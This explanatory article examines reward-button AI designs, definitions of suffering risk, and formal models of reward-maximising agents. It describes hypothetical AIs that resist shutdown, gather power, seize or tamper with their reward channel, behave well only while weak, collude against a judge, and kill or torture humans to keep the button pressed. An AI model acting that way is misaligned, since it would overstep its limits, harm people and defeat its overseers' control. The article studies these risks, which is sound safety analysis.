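# Suffering risks from AI that seeks a reward button

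## What is a reward-button design?

A reward-button design is a way of building an AI so that its reward comes from a physical button, which a person presses when satisfied with the AI's work. The developers train the AI to want the presses, then offer them in exchange for things they want, such as a working app, a better solar cell, or a million dollars. People who work on AI safety discuss the design because an AI that became more capable than the people holding the button might kill them, replace them, or keep them alive and force them to go on pressing. Writers disagree about whether this amounts to a serious s-risk, a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far.

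### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what happens. Programmers write a reward function, which is code that turns events into a number, higher when things go well, and the system adjusts itself to collect more reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at Astera, recalls in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that such systems made the news in the 2010s by playing Atari games and Go at a superhuman level. For a game, the reward function can be as simple as the score. Byrnes thinks that human brains also have a reward function, made up of innate drives such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good".

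More capable designs add a value function, which the system learns for itself. The reward function scores what has just happened, whereas the value function estimates in advance how much reward a situation or a plan will lead to. Alongside it the system has a world-model, its learned picture of how things work. Planning then goes in a loop. The system thinks up a course of action, predicts the results with the world-model, rates them with the value function, and drops the idea or carries it out. Afterwards the reward function delivers its number, and learning corrects the value function by the size of the surprise. The textbook rule for that correction, temporal-difference learning, is

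V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each prediction error moves the estimate.

A small example shows how wanting spreads backwards from the reward. Suppose a person walks to a button and presses it, and the AI sees both and immediately gets a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5, γ be 1 and all values start at zero. The sight of the press is worth 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The sight of the person walking over is still worth zero after the first press, because the sight of the press was worth zero until then, but it is worth 0.25 after the second and 0.5 after the third. Researchers call this credit assignment. Whatever reliably comes just before the reward gets credit first,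 and then whatever comes before that gets credit too.

Such an AI "wants" something when its value function rates that thing highly, which steers its plans towards it. The reward function shapes these wants but plays no part when the AI chooses a plan. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Their innate drives would score the drug well if they took it, but they refuse because their value function gives a low rating to the plan of taking it. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect rewrites their own reward function. A machine could do the same, and if it took a drastic step, such as editing its own reward code or sending a copy of itself elsewhere, a correction afterwards would come too late.

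### Byrnes's design

Programmers can put any code they like into the reward function, so they can connect it to a button on a wall. Byrnes worked through the consequences in *Reward button alignment* (2025), largely because he expects people to be tempted by this idea or something close to it. He has in mind a "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects, and that learns and plans roughly as in the loop above. Nobody has built one. His argument mostly doesn't apply to today's chatbots because, he says in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), they choose their outputs mainly by imitating human text.

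The order of steps matters. The developers first let the AI learn about the world, for example from YouTube videos in a closed-off training environment, so that it understands people and buttons before it receives any reward from the button. They must then make competing drives such as curiosity much weaker than the button's reward, or switch them off, and they can reset the value function to zero as a precaution. Next, they press the button a few times while the AI watches on a video feed. Without the video, the AI would not see the press coming and would credit the reward to whatever it was doing or thinking about at that moment. Finally, the developers build trust by promising to press the button under stated conditions and keeping those promises, so that the AI has good reason to expect the reward.

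Byrnes compares the presses to doses of an addictive drug. People don't become addicted by hearing that a drug exists, and in the same way the AI has to experience the reward, not just read about the button in its training data. He doesn't think it needs many doses. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, collected rewards millions of times before it played Go very well, but a person who has eaten one delicious meal can find the way back to the restaurant, even if that means booking a table and working out which bus to take during road works. The skill is already in the world-model, so the reward only has to supply a goal.

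Because an AI can understand an offer, its owner can promise to press the button in return for a whole task, instead of rewarding one small movement after another as a dog trainer must. In Byrnes's main example, the owner gives the AI a bank account with $100,000 of seed capital and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He will wait a year between the withdrawal and the press, and use that time to look for law-breaking or other "funny business". He alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AI has good reason to ask him in advance. The owner needs no special skill in supervising machines. Competent lawyers and accountants can do the checks, and a year gives the police and the public time to notice harms that the AI hid well.

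Byrnes admits that the bargain works only while the AI cannot brainwash the owner, steal the button, kidnap the owner's children or spread copies of itself across the internet. An AI that can turn $100,000 into $1 billion unaided can probably do some of those things, so he suggests security precautions or a less ambitious task, such as making a successful app.

Some readers doubted that the training would produce the intended desire. Human addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, or look for a better one, so a clever machine might treat the button as foreign to its other goals, or fix on some strange generalisation of it. Byrnes replied that addicts wish to quit because the drug competes with their other drives, which his procedure removes. He added that an AI that came to like red buttons in general would press some, get no reward, and lose the liking. This second reply is a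 good answer for an AI that keeps learning inside a secure laboratory, but a weaker one for an AI that has escaped, which may do something irreversible before experience corrects it. Another reader asked whether an AI reflecting on its own values would endorse only button presses, or also things it had learned to treat as signs of future presses, such as gaining knowledge and resources. Byrnes does not claim to know how the desire would generalise in a situation unlike any in training.

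Byrnes claims only that developers who want an AI to seek button presses can get one by following the steps. He agrees with Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, that trained agents need not come to want reward.

### A person, a button, or a signal

During training, three things always happen together: a person pushes the button, the button goes down, and the reward signal enters the AI. The AI could come to want any of them, and its behaviour would look much the same in each case as long as the laboratory stays in control.

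An AI might want a person to press the button, want the button to go down by any means, or want the reward signal itself, however it is produced. The term "button-seeker" covers the first two, and the third is a reward-maximiser. These goals lead to different behaviour once the AI is powerful enough to achieve one without the others. If it could build a robot to press the button, an AI that only wants the button to go down would be satisfied, but one that wants a person to press it would have no use for the robot. If it could cut the wire from the button and feed the largest possible number straight into its own reward channel, a reward-maximiser would have its ideal outcome. A button-seeker would have no reason to do this, since no button would go down. Only the AI that wants a person to press the button has a lasting need for people.

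Acting directly on one's own reward signal is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward areas of their own brains through implanted wires. Byrnes argues in the comments on his post that wanting a person to press the button is not wireheading, any more than wanting to eat when hungry is. People develop the desire to eat because eating brings reward, but a hungry person wants food. The button-seeker likewise wants an event in the world that its value function has learned to rate highly, and it can want this without caring about the reward that follows. He adds that an advanced AI will almost certainly prefer to keep its current values, even where changing them would bring more reward. A button-seeker offered the chance to wirehead might therefore decline, as many people decline heroin.

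Byrnes thinks the AI would probably not want reward for its own sake, though he does not rule it out. His later *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives some reason for caution. In it he describes how continued learning shapes an AI's desires to fit its reward function more and more closely, including the function's errors and loopholes, and he lists wireheading as a possible result. If a button-seeker tampered with its reward channel, by experiment or by accident, credit assignment would attach value to the tampering just as it had to the button press. So although button-seekers and reward-maximisers are distinct by definition, an actual button-seeker may become a reward-maximiser.

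Hiding the button also changes what the AI wants. In a variant Byrnes considers, the AI sends an email, and the developers pause it, read the email, assign a score, and then restart it with the reward going directly into its system. The AI never sees a button press, so sending the email gets the credit for the reward. Byrnes still thinks this is a bad plan, because he expects an AI trained this way to want to get a copy of itself onto the internet and gather power there.

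### The motive to take control

A button-seeker works only to get the button pressed. It builds an app because someone will press the button afterwards, and it would be just as satisfied with the press and no app. While the AI is weak, honest work is the most reliable way to get a press, and both sides benefit. As it grows more capable, it gains other options, some of which take less effort or produce more presses. Byrnes suggests a mental exercise in his 2026 essay. If people are told that an AI earns reward when its supervisor presses "approve", they think of helpful ways to please the supervisor. If they are told that it will "ruthlessly maximize" the presses, they soon think of it kidnapping the supervisor's children to keep him pressing nonstop.

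Even an AI that had already seized the button would have reason to go further. People could still take the button back, smash it, or switch the AI off, and any of these would end the presses. Money, copies of itself and control over its surroundings would all make future presses more secure. The same logic applies to almost any long-term goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different aims find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Byrnes calls the design "a terrible plan" because even a desire as trivial as wanting a button pressed gives the AI a motive to disempower everyone who might interfere.

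In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Byrnes quotes, Nick Bostrom tried to show how operators could make rebellion a bad bet for an AI. He replaces the button with secret strings of numbers, which the AI values and cannot guess, and which its operators can destroy if it reaches for them. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose that cooperation carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next string and rebellion carries at least a 2% risk. Counting only that one string, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of what the AI still stands to gain. Rebellion is worth at most 0.98, assuming the AI gets every remaining string if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so cooperation is better by about one part in ten thousand.

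That is weak support. Bostrom himself pointed out that operators change their minds, raise the standard or become incapacitated, and even a small risk of this is enough to reverse the result of the calculation. Byrnes also objects that developers cannot simply give a trained AI a utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them) in the exact shape the scheme requires. He rates the secret strings as only marginally better than a button on a wall.

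He is slightly more favorable toward using the button as a stopgap. Developers could offer presses for a better method of making AI safe, and have two copies of the AI debate whether a proposed method would work, rewarding whichever was more convincing. But an AI may find it easier to write a persuasive plan than a sound one, and easier still to persuade someone to give it internet access. Both debaters would also want control of the buttons, which gives them a reason to work together against the judge.

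We can't infer from this how much suffering would follow if the AI succeeded. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introductory series that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes warns that a reward button could lead to an AI that tortures people unless they press it. Yet in his analysis of the button design, he judges the risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk) to be very low. Simon Skade doubted this judgment in a comment on the post.

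## When does a terrible outcome count as an s-risk?

Skade, who comments under the user name Towards_Keeperhood, found it ironic that Byrnes described an AI forcing people to press a button over and over, and a few lines later rated the s-risk as very low. Byrnes replied that he was using the term for something much larger. He wrote that people who talk about s-risks typically imagine an AI that captures the energy of every star in the local supercluster and creates something like 10⁴⁰ person-years of torture. He thought that trillions of person-years of intense torture might still qualify, but billions probably would not, and he would just call that "very very bad".

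Skade mostly conceded. He had been thinking of s-risk as expected suffering, with each outcome weighted by its probability. He agreed that most of that might come from utility inversion, where an AI steers towards the outcomes that some utility function ranks lowest. He added that he really had been picturing 10⁴⁰ humans forced to press reward buttons, but he didn't consider the disagreement important.

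If an AI held everyone alive captive, about eight billion people, it would take 125 years to reach one trillion person-years. If it tortured all of humanity for ten years and then killed everyone, the total would be 80 billion person-years, and Byrnes would probably not call that an s-risk. A design can therefore have a "very low" s-risk in his sense and still have a substantial chance of ending in something worse than any atrocity in history, which readers may miss if they see his verdict without the exchange beneath it.

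### The competing definitions

Under the most common definition, a terrible outcome counts as an s-risk if its suffering would "vastly" exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, also require the suffering to be severe. The definition covers any being that can suffer, anywhere, from any cause. It gives no figure for "vastly", so people can agree on how much suffering an outcome contains and still disagree about whether it qualifies. In his talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, Max Daniel adds that the suffering must be involuntary, which could matter if an AI altered its captives until they liked pressing the button.

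Even a good future can contain more suffering than a fixed baseline if it is large enough. Suppose that 10³⁵ people live happily across many galaxies and each has one hour-long headache. Together they would have about 10³¹ person-years of headache, far more than all the years that people have lived on Earth. Sotala and Gloor's word "severe" excludes this case, but some versions of the definition leave the word out. Lukas Gloor reports in *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* that he and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on s-risks, kept hearing the complaint that calling a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches an "s-risk" seemed to imply that people should prevent it, which the group had never meant. Gloor also worried that applying the term to risks nobody would treat as a priority made s-risks in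 general look unimportant.

The old definition has more trouble with a future in which humanity settles many planets and makes each one much like present-day Earth. The suffering there would be severe, and the total would easily pass the baseline. Yet many people would accept that future, and few would put it in the same category as a universe full of torture.

The group therefore changed its wording. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Gloor, now defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that our actions can affect. In his later post, Gloor requires the suffering to be both astronomical in scope, for example more than Earth has seen so far, and large compared with other expected sources of future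 suffering. He measures it by expected scope, meaning probability times magnitude, so Skade's use of the word was not unusual.

The drawback of this change is that the label now depends on a forecast of how much suffering the future will contain. Consider an AI that tortures everyone on Earth for a century, which adds up to 800 billion person-years. This would be an enormous addition to the future suffering expected by someone who thinks humanity will stay on Earth and slowly get rid of disease and poverty. But someone who expects 10³⁰ person-years of suffering across many galaxies, and thinks that we could influence it, would see an addition of less than a billionth of a billionth. They would have to say that the torture of all humanity was not an s-risk, even if it were certain to happen. People can reasonably hold very different forecasts, so the newer definition helps more with setting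 research priorities than with classifying a particular outcome.

At least one researcher who has worked on s-risks weighs suffering against happiness, reserving the term for astronomical suffering that makes the value of the whole future negative. This test is stricter than Althaus and Gloor's, who count as an s-risk an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy beings outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, so on most ways of adding up happiness and suffering, the future is still good and the event fails the stricter test. But someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture may judge the same future to be negative. Under the stricter test, what counts as an s-risk therefore depends on one's ethics.

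Sotala and Gloor avoid some of this trouble by giving different outcomes separate names. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", the population at some point is so large that even if only a small fraction of it suffers, that suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", more people at some point have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", this is true when we count everyone who will ever live.

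Captivity on Earth fits these categories awkwardly. If an AI kept eight billion people in misery and nobody else was left, the world would be in a net suffering outcome from the first day. It might never be in an astronomical suffering outcome, because the suffering of eight billion people at any one moment cannot exceed all the suffering in history. It would have to accumulate over centuries. Sotala and Gloor mention in a footnote that one could add a category for astronomical suffering summed across generations, which would cover a long captivity on Earth, but they leave it out to keep the scheme simple.

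### Extinction and fates worse than death

Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the best-known example. An AI that kept people alive but took away all control over their future would also qualify, whether or not anyone suffered.

*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an AI Alignment Forum reference page by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, distinguishes s-risks from extinction with four examples. An AI might kill everyone, which is extinction without an s-risk. It might kill everyone and then simulate many suffering alien civilisations, which is both. It might fill the universe with severe suffering while people survive, which is an s-risk without extinction. Or it might keep people as "pets", limiting their growth but causing no immense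 suffering, which is neither, although humanity has still lost its potential. People forced to press a reward button would, like the pets, have survived without control over their future. Whether their situation is also an s-risk depends on how many of them there are, how long it lasts and how badly they suffer.

Writers disagree about whether every s-risk is an existential risk. Daniel treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and so do ignoranceprior and colleagues, citing Bostrom's definition. The future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones is a counterexample if humanity's "potential" means the chance to build a vast and mostly happy civilisation, but not if it means a future free of severe suffering, because that potential has been lost. The disagreement is about the meaning of "potential" and has little to do with AI.

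Bostrom also classified risks on a grid by scope and severity. Sotala and Gloor point out that his 2013 version had a column for "hellish" severity, one step beyond "terminal", with no concrete outcomes in it. They add some. At the personal scale, a stolen car is endurable, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is hellish. At the global scale, the corresponding examples are a thinning ozone layer, extinction and a "global hellscape".

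As evidence that some fates are worse than death, Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses. Most rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. The patients were judging conditions they had not yet experienced, so the survey is weak evidence about what living with them is like. Sotala and Gloor put more weight on the people who choose voluntary euthanasia where it is legal. By either measure, conditions far less severe than torture can be worse than death.

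The grid has no axis for time. An AI that tormented everyone on Earth for a week and one that did so for a million years would both create a global hellscape, although the second would cause about 50 million times as much suffering.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, uses "hyperexistential risk" for an AI outcome worse than a quick death for everyone, and argues that developers should keep their designs far from any that could produce one. A century of torture for all humanity would qualify, since its victims would have been better off dead, but by Byrnes's count it falls short of a trillion person-years. ignoranceprior and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. They are unsure whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk, but think that every s-risk is arguably hyperexistential. Althaus and Gloor's mostly happy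 future makes the second claim doubtful, because few of its 10³⁵ happy inhabitants would prefer that everyone had died.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, says that a totalitarian dictatorship could be worse than extinction if it never ended and people kept suffering under it. It adds that s-risk researchers are often concerned with even worse outcomes. An AI that ruled over human button pressers might closely resemble such a dictatorship.

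### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Researchers also classify s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a scheme from the researcher Tobias Baumann. An s-risk is incidental if agents cause the suffering only as a side effect of their actions. It is agential if an intelligent being causes the suffering on purpose. It is natural if no agent is involved, as when animals starve or eat each other on planets that no civilisation has reached.

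The guide uses slavery as its historical example of the incidental kind. Slaveholders wanted labour, and they mostly permitted the suffering because they gave no moral weight to the people who did the work, though the guide notes that they inflicted corporal punishment deliberately. Future agents might treat digital workers the same way, or spread wildlife to other planets without considering how the animals would fare. Agential s-risks could come from a sadistic dictator, from a desire to punish wrongdoers, or from AIs that do not value suffering but cause it as a tactic in a conflict with other AIs.

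Slavery involved both incidental and agential suffering, and forced button pressing could too, for much the same reason. If an AI kept its pressers hungry and crowded because comfort used up resources, their suffering would be incidental. If it tortured those who refused to press, the suffering would be agential, because the AI would be causing it to get them to press. The difference affects what might prevent the suffering. An AI that neglects its captives might stop if it cared even slightly about their welfare, or if comfortable captives pressed more reliably, but one that uses pain as a threat has a reason to keep inflicting it, at least until it finds a more efficient way to make people obey.

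Describing these types does not make any of them probable. The guide says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

### Counting the suffering on Earth so far

To apply the common definition, we need some estimate of the suffering that Earth has already seen. Nobody has measured it, but we can begin with the number of years that people have lived. Demographers commonly estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. They have no records for most of that time, so the number rests partly on guesses about prehistoric populations. Many of those people died in childhood, and an average lifespan of 30 years is a reasonable assumption. Then

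117 billion × 30 years ≈ 3.5 trillion person-years.

Byrnes's rough boundary at "trillions", for which he gave no derivation, is close to the total number of years that all people have lived. That total is 2.3 trillion if the average lifespan is 20 years and 4.7 trillion if it is 40.

Suppose an AI holds eight billion people captive, keeping them alive or replacing them as they die. After 100 years, the captives have lived 800 billion person-years, a little under a quarter of the total lived by everyone before them. They match that total after about 440 years, and after 1,000 years they have lived 8 trillion person-years, a little over twice the total. After a billion years, they have lived 8 × 10¹⁸ person-years, more than two million times the total.

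This comparison treats a year of captivity as no worse than an average year of human life, and it leaves out animals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. If the number rose steadily, the total was about 2 trillion animals. Most were chickens, which farmers usually kill within weeks, so three months is a generous guess at the animals' average lifespan. That gives half a trillion animal-years, without counting fish or any farming before 1970. If a chicken's year counts the same as a person's, the baseline rises from 3.5 to 4 trillion, and the captives need 500 years to match it instead of 440.

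Counting wild animals changes the result. There is no good census for the distant past, so this estimate assumes a round average of one trillion wild vertebrates, most of them fish, alive at any time over the past 500 million years. Together they would have lived 5 × 10²⁰ animal-years, over 100 million times the human total. Eight billion captives would need more than 60 billion years to match that, several times the age of the universe.

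The table shows the captives' total as a multiple of each baseline, counting every year of life equally.

| Whose past counts | Years lived so far | Captivity of 100 years | Captivity of 1,000 years | Captivity of a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 trillion | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.3 million |
| People and farmed land animals | 4 trillion | 0.2 | 2 | 2 million |
| People, farmed land animals and wild vertebrates | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.0000000016 | 0.000000016 | 0.016 |

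Counting insects would raise the threshold further. A commonly quoted estimate is that ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any one time. That many over 500 million years would add 5 × 10²⁷ animal-years. Byrnes's 10⁴⁰ is still about two trillion times larger. An outcome of that size is an s-risk whichever animals one counts, but whether captivity on Earth is an s-risk depends on that choice.

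Counting lives instead of years gives yet another answer. Sotala and Gloor's pan-generational test counts the people whose lives are mostly unhappy. If an AI kept the same eight billion people alive and unhappy for a million years, they would never outnumber the 117 billion born before them, assuming most of those were happy on balance. If it let each captive die at 50 and bred a replacement, the unhappy would outnumber the earlier people after about 730 years. The amount of suffering at any moment might be the same in both cases, which is a good reason to count years when the question is about captivity.

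### Intensity and moral weight

A year of life is not a fixed amount of suffering. Most people in history were not in torment for most of their lives, so a year under torture should count for more than an average year. One way to write this is

total suffering = number of beings × years × intensity × moral weight,

added up over every group. Intensity is how badly a being suffers in a typical year. Moral weight is how much a given amount of suffering matters in one kind of being compared with another. People often run the two together when they discuss animals, but they are different. Someone might think that a fish feels less pain than a person, or that it feels the same pain but that this matters less, or both.

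The more intensely captives suffer, the sooner their suffering exceeds the human baseline. If a captive's year is ten times as bad as an average year of past human life, eight billion captives match all previous human suffering after 44 years. If it is a hundred times as bad, they match it in under four and a half years, and a century of captivity comes to about 23 times the suffering of everyone who lived before. Byrnes's threshold does not account for this difference in intensity because he compares amounts of torture with one another. The common definition compares torture with ordinary history, most of which was much milder. A century of torture for all humanity comes to 800 billion person-years, which falls short of his threshold but might well meet the common definition.

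The word "vastly", however, raises the threshold. No fact about suffering determines how large a multiple it implies, but if we take it to mean a thousand times as much, the captives would have to suffer for about 440,000 years at equal intensity, or 4,400 years if their lives are a hundred times as bad.

Wild animals have lived so many years in total that only an extremely low moral weight would remove them from the sum. If one year of a wild vertebrate's life counts for a millionth of a captive's year, the captives would still need about 63,000 years to match the wild vertebrates' total. For wild vertebrates to add no more to the sum than humanity does, each of their years would have to count for less than about one 140-millionth of a human year. Some people would accept a weight that low, or zero, for animals that they think cannot suffer. Such a weight is hard to defend for mammals and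 birds, which are a small part of the assumed trillion but still add up to a large number over 500 million years.

Some ethical views also reject simply adding up suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe the widespread intuition that no quantity of minor pains can be worse than torture. On that view, the baseline includes only past suffering as bad as torture, not ordinary aches and hunger. If 1% of past human life was that bad, the baseline shrinks to 35 billion person-years, and eight billion tortured captives would exceed it in under five years. Prioritarians, who give more weight to helping those who are worse off, would also count the captives' suffering more heavily, though how much more depends on the version of the view.

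Definitions of s-risk use total suffering, though some people would prefer to measure suffering per person because a larger population naturally contains more suffering. By that measure, a world containing only a thousand tortured button pressers is as bad as one containing only 10⁴⁰ of them. If everyone is being tortured, adding people whose torture is slightly milder would also count as an improvement, because it lowers the average. Most people would say that adding them makes things worse, which is why the definitions use totals.

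Whether captivity on Earth could count as an s-risk therefore depends heavily on whether the baseline of past suffering includes wild animals. If it includes only people, torture of the whole human population could exceed the baseline within a few decades and vastly exceed it within some thousands of years. If it also includes wild animals at anything close to equal weight, even a billion years of such torture would not be enough, and an AI would need far more captives than Earth has people.

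## What would a button-seeking AI do with people once it had power?

Whether an AI that took power would keep any captives depends on exactly what it wanted. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes lists several things a button-seeker might do and says it is hard to predict which. He thinks it would "probably want to wipe out most or all humans" so that they couldn't interfere with the button. But it might also force people to press the button, make them want to press it, or turn them into a tame species that looks human and presses it enthusiastically. The table gives his list, with the goal that would lead to each outcome. Byrnes doesn't discuss how much people would suffer in each case, so the last column is a judgment based only on the AI's method.

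| What the AI does | Goal that leads to it | Do people survive? | Would their lives contain intense suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces people to press | A person presses the button | Some, as captives | Probably, from threats, punishment and exhaustion |
| Drugs or brainwashes people into wanting to press | A person presses the button | Some, as captives | Perhaps little while it works, but failed attempts and withdrawal could be severe |
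| Breeds a tame species of eager pressers | A person, or something close enough to one, presses the button | Only their altered descendants | Unclear for the final species, possibly a great deal for the generations before it |
| Builds a robot to press | The button goes down | Only if the AI sees no danger in them | The goal gives no reason for any |
| Wires up more buttons | A person presses, or the buttons go down | Depends on who or what presses them | As much as the pressers suffer, multiplied by their number |
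| Kills most or all people | Any goal that people could interfere with | Few or none | Briefly, unless they die slowly |

Several of these outcomes could happen in sequence. An AI might kill most people, force the rest to press the button, and replace them once it had built robots. Extra buttons would help it only if something pressed them, so an AI that required humans to do the pressing would then want more people.

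Most of the older theory is about reward-maximisers, which need neither people nor a button.

### AIXI and the button

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. No computer could carry out its calculations, but the model shows what an agent with unlimited thinking power would do if it cared only about reward. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward.

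AIXI doesn't know how its world works. It therefore considers every computer program that would have produced everything it has seen so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Its score for an action a is

score(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a)

summed over all of those programs. Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. R(q, a) is the total reward that AIXI would collect, up to its planning horizon, if q were the true world and AIXI took action a and then carried on with its best plan. A program that is 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest score.

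Suppose AIXI's users press a reward button whenever it gives them a useful answer. One program that fits this history describes a world in which useful answers bring reward. In another, button presses bring reward, and people happen to press after useful answers. The two programs predict the same rewards while the users control the button, but different rewards if AIXI seized the button and held it down. In that case, the second program predicts the maximum reward in every round, far more than AIXI could get by answering questions. If AIXI gives that program enough weight, it takes the button. The formula contains no term for the users' welfare, so they affect the score only by changing how much reward AIXI gets.

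According to a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. He expected such agents to kill their users and take the button as soon as they could do so safely. While an agent was weak, it would ask for clarification and avoid unpleasant surprises, because its users would otherwise withhold reward. Once it could stop them from withholding reward, it would have no further reason to please them, and it would have a reason to kill them because they might take the button back. On this view, users can learn very little about what an agent will do later from its good behaviour while it is weak.

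An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might put the button on a spaceship and leave, since that could be safer than fighting everyone on Earth. A much stronger AI might find it safer to kill everyone, because people left behind could pursue it or build a rival. Neither choice gives the AI a reason to keep captives.

### Agents that alter their own inputs

AIXI sits outside the world it acts on, whereas a real machine is part of its surroundings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) removed this assumption in two steps. They first gave the agent a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets it rewrite its inputs before they reach it. A reward-maximiser would set the box to deliver the largest possible reward, 1, in every round.

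They also worked out when it would start. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent earns full reward if no box exists. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

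P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is 67% sure that it has a box, or 91% sure if the average is 0.9. Users can delay the switch by giving higher rewards, but for any average below 1, the agent stops working for them once it is confident enough that it has a box.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others: one designed to reach a set goal, one to predict its inputs correctly, and one to gain knowledge. The first two would also use the box to deceive themselves. The knowledge-seeker would avoid relying on it, because false inputs would teach it nothing about the world.

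In the second step, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In the simple case they considered, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to zero. The agent then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so a reward-maximiser has the same best strategy as an agent that aims only to survive. They compare the agent's use of the box to human drug use, but add that the agent could still reason and receive information from the world. Their arguments are informal, and the result about survival comes from that one case, though they think it applies more widely.

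A survival agent does not need people to press a button. It might kill people who threatened its code, but it could also hide or negotiate. Ring and Orseau mention both as ways for the goal-seeking agent to reach safety.

Bill Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents can avoid this problem. If an agent's utility function ranks states of the world as represented in its own model, false inputs do not help it achieve its goals. The agent does need an accurate model. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

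Like Hibbard's agent, Byrnes's button-seeker aims to cause an event in the world. This gives it less reason to wirehead, but is worse for anyone the AI might hold captive, because the event may require a living person.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent could alter its inputs and asked whether it would. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked how an agent would work out what its reward means. They concluded that the agent may decide that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that no observation could prove this wrong.

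In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. An agent watches the number through a camera and gets it as a reward. The agent should realise that its reward could equal either the number on the box or the number the camera sees, since both explanations fit its experience equally well. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent drops the first explanation and tries to make the camera see a 1 forever.

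Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent thinks up explanations of its environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the explanation that its goal is the physical signal.
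4. It can test the two explanations against each other at little cost, whichever is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the experiment and act on the result. The fifth makes it likely that there is some way to seize control of the reward, and the sixth makes it likely that people would lose if they tried to stop the agent.

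The argument that this would lead to human extinction depends on energy. However well the agent protects its camera, some risk remains from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans, and it can always use more energy to reduce that risk. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth and leave them none to live on. That includes the energy needed to grow food, according to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the research.

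This would be an enormous but short catastrophe. If eight billion people starved over two months, they would suffer for about 1.3 billion person-years in total, which Byrnes would probably not call an s-risk. If the agent killed everyone within a day, the total would be about 22 million person-years.

Cohen accepts that particular designs can break his assumptions. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably take winning at chess to be its goal, which breaks the third. A short-sighted agent might not gain enough from the experiment to run it, which breaks the fourth, and one sealed in a room with its operator might be unable to reach its reward, which breaks the fifth. He doubts that developers will reliably choose such designs, because long-term planning and continued learning are useful. Using chances of survival that he considers optimistic, he estimates at least a 39%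 chance of an existential catastrophe if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. This estimate covers everyone dying but not prolonged suffering.

### Objections to the argument

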